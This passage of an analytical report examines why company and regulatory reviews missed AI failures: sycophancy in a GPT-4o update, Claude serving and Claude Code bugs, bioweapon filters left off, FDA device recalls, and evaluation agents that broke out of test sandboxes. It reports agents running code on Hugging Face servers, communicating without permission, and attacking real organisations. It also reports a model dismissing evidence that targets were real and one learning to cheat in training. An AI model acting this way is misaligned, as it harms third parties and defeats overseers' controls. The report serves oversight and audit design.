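Over the weekend after the release, OpenAI saw from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

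### Faults in the software around Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and hardware that run its models. The faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although the models had not changed.

| Fault | Effect | Period | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers | From 5 August until mid-September | 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16 per cent in the worst hour |
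| A wrong setting on one type of chip | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, and obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | Three models, on Anthropic's own service |
| A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Late August to 12 September | Confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |

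Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It also requires the same quality from every type of chip, so its reviews were meant to catch these faults but missed them.

A benchmark could miss the first fault because the fault would barely change the score. Suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of 500 test questions correctly. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers and they all fail, the score drops to 79.4 per cent. Chance alone often moves a score on 500 questions by nearly two points. The real effect was probably even harder to see, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

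Users had a better chance of noticing. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8 per cent of messages, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30 per cent chance of at least one going astray (1 − 0.992⁴⁵), if each message is independent. But the errors clustered, because a follow-up message tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

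Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Privacy rules that protect customers also left its engineers with too little access to the conversations they were investigating. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much worse. Complaints jumped the same day, but nobody immediately connected the jump to the change.

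The compiler bug was harder to foresee. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for another problem, which happened to hide the bug. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the systems that customers use. Seven months later it had to explain another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in spring 2026:

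1. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code reasons by default, to shorten delays. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality, so this was a known trade-off that many users disliked, and no review missed it. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
2. On 26 March, it released software that was meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on discarding it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
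3. On 16 April, it instructed the model to keep its replies short. Weeks of testing had shown no decline, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3 per cent drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Many staff were using a different version from the public one, and even when they tried the public version, another experiment hid the bug in most sessions. The bug also appeared only after an hour's break, so a tester who ran one task from start to finish would miss it.

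Anthropic later had Claude models review the faulty code along with the related code they needed. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 missed it even with the additional code.

Users again noticed the problem first. InfoQ (2026) reports that one of them, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 session files with more than 234,000 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from studying code before editing it to editing straight away. Anthropic did not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms she described closely matched the faults the company found.

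The models that Anthropic rents to other companies were unaffected in 2026, because all three changes were in the products built around them. Even hourly tests of the models alone would not have exposed the problems. The refund vendor should therefore run its nightly tests through the whole agent, including the mail software and the refund tool.

### Agents under test that attacked real systems

When a company tests whether a model can break into computers, the test environment becomes a safeguard, and someone has to verify that it works. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both learned that they had not verified theirs well enough.

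The better-known case is the intrusion into Hugging Face in July, when containment failed during OpenAI's tests of several models' hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

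OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about. At least one internal review therefore covered containment. OpenAI's summary does not detail what that review examined, and it mentions no outside review of the environment before the incident.

OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. It also left out the protections in customers' versions because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, the instructions and software from the public product made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

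The test's design encouraged agents to misbehave. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the intrusion. An agent that cannot solve a task and has no approved way to give up has a reason to try things nobody intended. A reviewer could have asked whether every task had a solution and what an agent should do if it found none.

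OpenAI had several warnings:

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with others without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
2. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff on duty traced it to the agents and decided that the evaluation could continue, as Axios reports.
3. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed some weaknesses, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. The people in charge did not know how significant the earlier observations were.

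Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the connection the next day. One change OpenAI has since made is a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. No such rule existed on 27 June, when staff continued the test.

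Outsiders have examined only part of this. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. The investigators' scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and earlier incidents from training, according to their text, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted. The public account of how staff handled the warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general has since demanded documents from the company as part of an investigation, which does not establish fault.

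Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside partner, Irregular, had built test environments that were meant to have no internet access. They were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and the models attacked the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

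Neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had identified all three incidents, which involved only six runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

Before July, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation records, and only after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If it had drawn 5 per cent of these runs at random, it would have had about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.95⁶). Testing the connection before the first run would have taken far less effort and been more reliable.

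Even the special search missed a set of runs, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident, then thought to date from April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident had gone undetected for about seven. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious as these four.

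The longer investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models wrote that they believed everything was simulated. It now thinks the models were too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and too willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviours before, but its pre-release audits, which look for exactly such behaviours, missed how severe they could be. None of those audits had included a hacking exercise with mixed evidence about whether the targets were real and no permitted solution.

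Outside evaluators need secure environments too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, but this is too little information to tell whether any review covered the test environment.

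### Filters switched off for eleven months

Anthropic also discovered that the classifiers it uses to block help with biological weapons had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The classifiers were off from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

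A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged messages. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside suppliers had vetted these people, many without checks that could have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

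In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger as very low. The review did not catch the fault because its scope wrongly left out the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating for that month to low. The Next Web does not report who noticed the fault.

An accountant examining these filters at the refund vendor would want a list of every route by which a message can reach the model, and would then send a forbidden test message through each one. A sample of messages from the public website, however large, would have shown the filters working perfectly.

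### Recalls of medical devices

Companies describe individual failures without reporting how many products did not fail. Medical devices are a rare case where both can be counted, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised and a database of recalls.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched AI medical devices to recalls in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 devices (6.3 per cent), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 recalls, and delays or loss of function led to another 44. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

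Recalls came early. Manufacturers began 79 of the 182 (43.4 per cent) within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all devices that used the same route to market. Many AI devices were new, however, and a device that has been on sale for only a year cannot have a recall in its third. The researchers' survival estimates allow for this:

| Time since clearance | Devices still without a recall | Average fall per year since the previous row |
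|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.6% | 3.4 points |
| 3 years | 93.5% | About 1.6 points |
| 5 years | 91.8% | About 0.9 points |

The risk of a first recall was therefore about twice as high in the first year as in the next two.

Nearly all of these devices reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), which does not require the manufacturer to test them prospectively on people. Lee and colleagues sorted the devices by the testing reported in the FDA's public summaries: none, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial. After adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If, for example, 4 per cent of validated devices were recalled, about 10 per cent of otherwise similar devices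 without validation would be.

This association does not prove that validation prevents recalls. As with security certificates, careful manufacturers may be more likely both to run trials and to build good products. Manufacturers may also have run tests that do not appear in the public summary.

Publicly traded companies made 53.2 per cent of the devices but accounted for 91.8 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. It may also be that large companies sell more units, so more people can find the faults.

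The 6.3 per cent does not measure how often the FDA missed a fault. Some faults may have arisen after clearance, from a manufacturing problem or a later change to the software. The review usually did not require a trial on patients, so any fault that only such a trial would reveal was again outside its scope. On the other hand, some faulty devices are never recalled, and the study leaves out repairs that manufacturers made through ordinary software updates.

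### Sorting the cases by cause

The table assigns causes to the AI cases. Companies rarely name a single cause, so the choice of a main one is a judgement.

| Case | Was the fault in a review's scope? | Main cause | Also contributed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes, but no test measured it | Warning overruled | Test unlike use | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback |
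| Claude's serving faults, 2025 | Yes | Changed after review | Too little access | Users |
| Claude Code's memory bug and short replies, 2026 | Yes | Test unlike use | Too little access | Users |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Yes, but the details of the sandbox review are not in OpenAI's summary | Warning overruled | Control not operating | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's open test environments, 2026 | Unknown for the connection; yes for the models' behaviour | Control not operating | Outside the scope of most monitoring | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
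| Anthropic's biological filters, 2025–26 | No | Control not operating | Outside scope | Not reported |

The attack on LiteLLM, which came after the period that any earlier audit covered, would belong under "changed after review".

Some faults fit none of the six causes. The flaws in OpenAI's sandbox and the compiler bug at Anthropic were in scope, and engineers with full access had worked on both systems, but the faults were hard to find. A reviewer can do everything properly and still miss such a fault, which is a good reason to have a second safeguard.

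Almost all the reviews in the table were first-party checks. None of the companies' accounts describes an outside reviewer missing a fault that was in scope. The cases are therefore good evidence of how companies miss their own mistakes, but they provide little evidence about whether independent auditors would do better.

### Do hindsight and publicity exaggerate the misses?

Warnings look much clearer in hindsight. The employee who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June did not know that it would end in an intrusion. If one alert in 200 signalled a real intrusion and stopping a test cost £5,000, stopping for every alert would cost £1 million per intrusion prevented, which would be worthwhile only if an intrusion did more than £1 million of damage. Outsiders cannot judge the employee's decision fairly without knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The same applies to the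 testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, since they may have felt the same about updates that caused no trouble. The criticism of OpenAI is stronger when it is based on the sighting in May, the alert in June and the outage in July together than on any one of them.

Hindsight can also make repairs look better than they are, and may have done so when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring. Anthropic's equivalent test is more believable because part of the result was unfavourable. One of its new monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

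Published cases probably overstate how often reviews fail, because a failure that a review prevents seldom makes the news. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after it noticed that a model was learning to cheat. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems that it then had to fix. Few people would have heard of either case if the company had not described them while explaining its later failures. Outside reviewers have also found serious faults in time, such as those in ChatGPT Agent.

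Undetected failures are even less visible than prevented ones. The organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic looked for them only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. It came across the January incident while preparing files for someone else. Human reviewers at Anthropic had also dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Published cases therefore leave out both prevented and undetected failures, and nobody knows which group is larger.

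The device study is not limited to publicised failures, since the FDA's records include recalls that no newspaper reported. But it leaves out the faults that the FDA's reviewers stopped, so the 60 recalled devices are not enough to calculate the share of faulty devices that reviewers caught. If reviewers had turned away or corrected 240 other devices that would have needed a recall, they would have caught 80 per cent of such devices (240 out of 300). If they had stopped only 20, they would have caught 25 per cent (20 out of 80).

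The hindsight objection is a good reason not to calculate a miss rate from these cases. It is weaker against an analysis of their causes, because some of the weaknesses were visible before anyone knew the outcome. A fair test is whether a reviewer could have found the weakness with a routine question. Anyone could have asked whether Anthropic's test machines were offline, and checked by trying to open a web page. Asking which activities the monitors and filters didn't cover would have exposed OpenAI's unmonitored evaluations and Anthropic's contractor platforms. Sycophancy is a less clear case, but OpenAI's own rules discouraged it, so a reviewer who compared the rules with the list of tests would have found that it was missing. The hindsight objection does apply to the compiler bug, which no routine question would have revealed.
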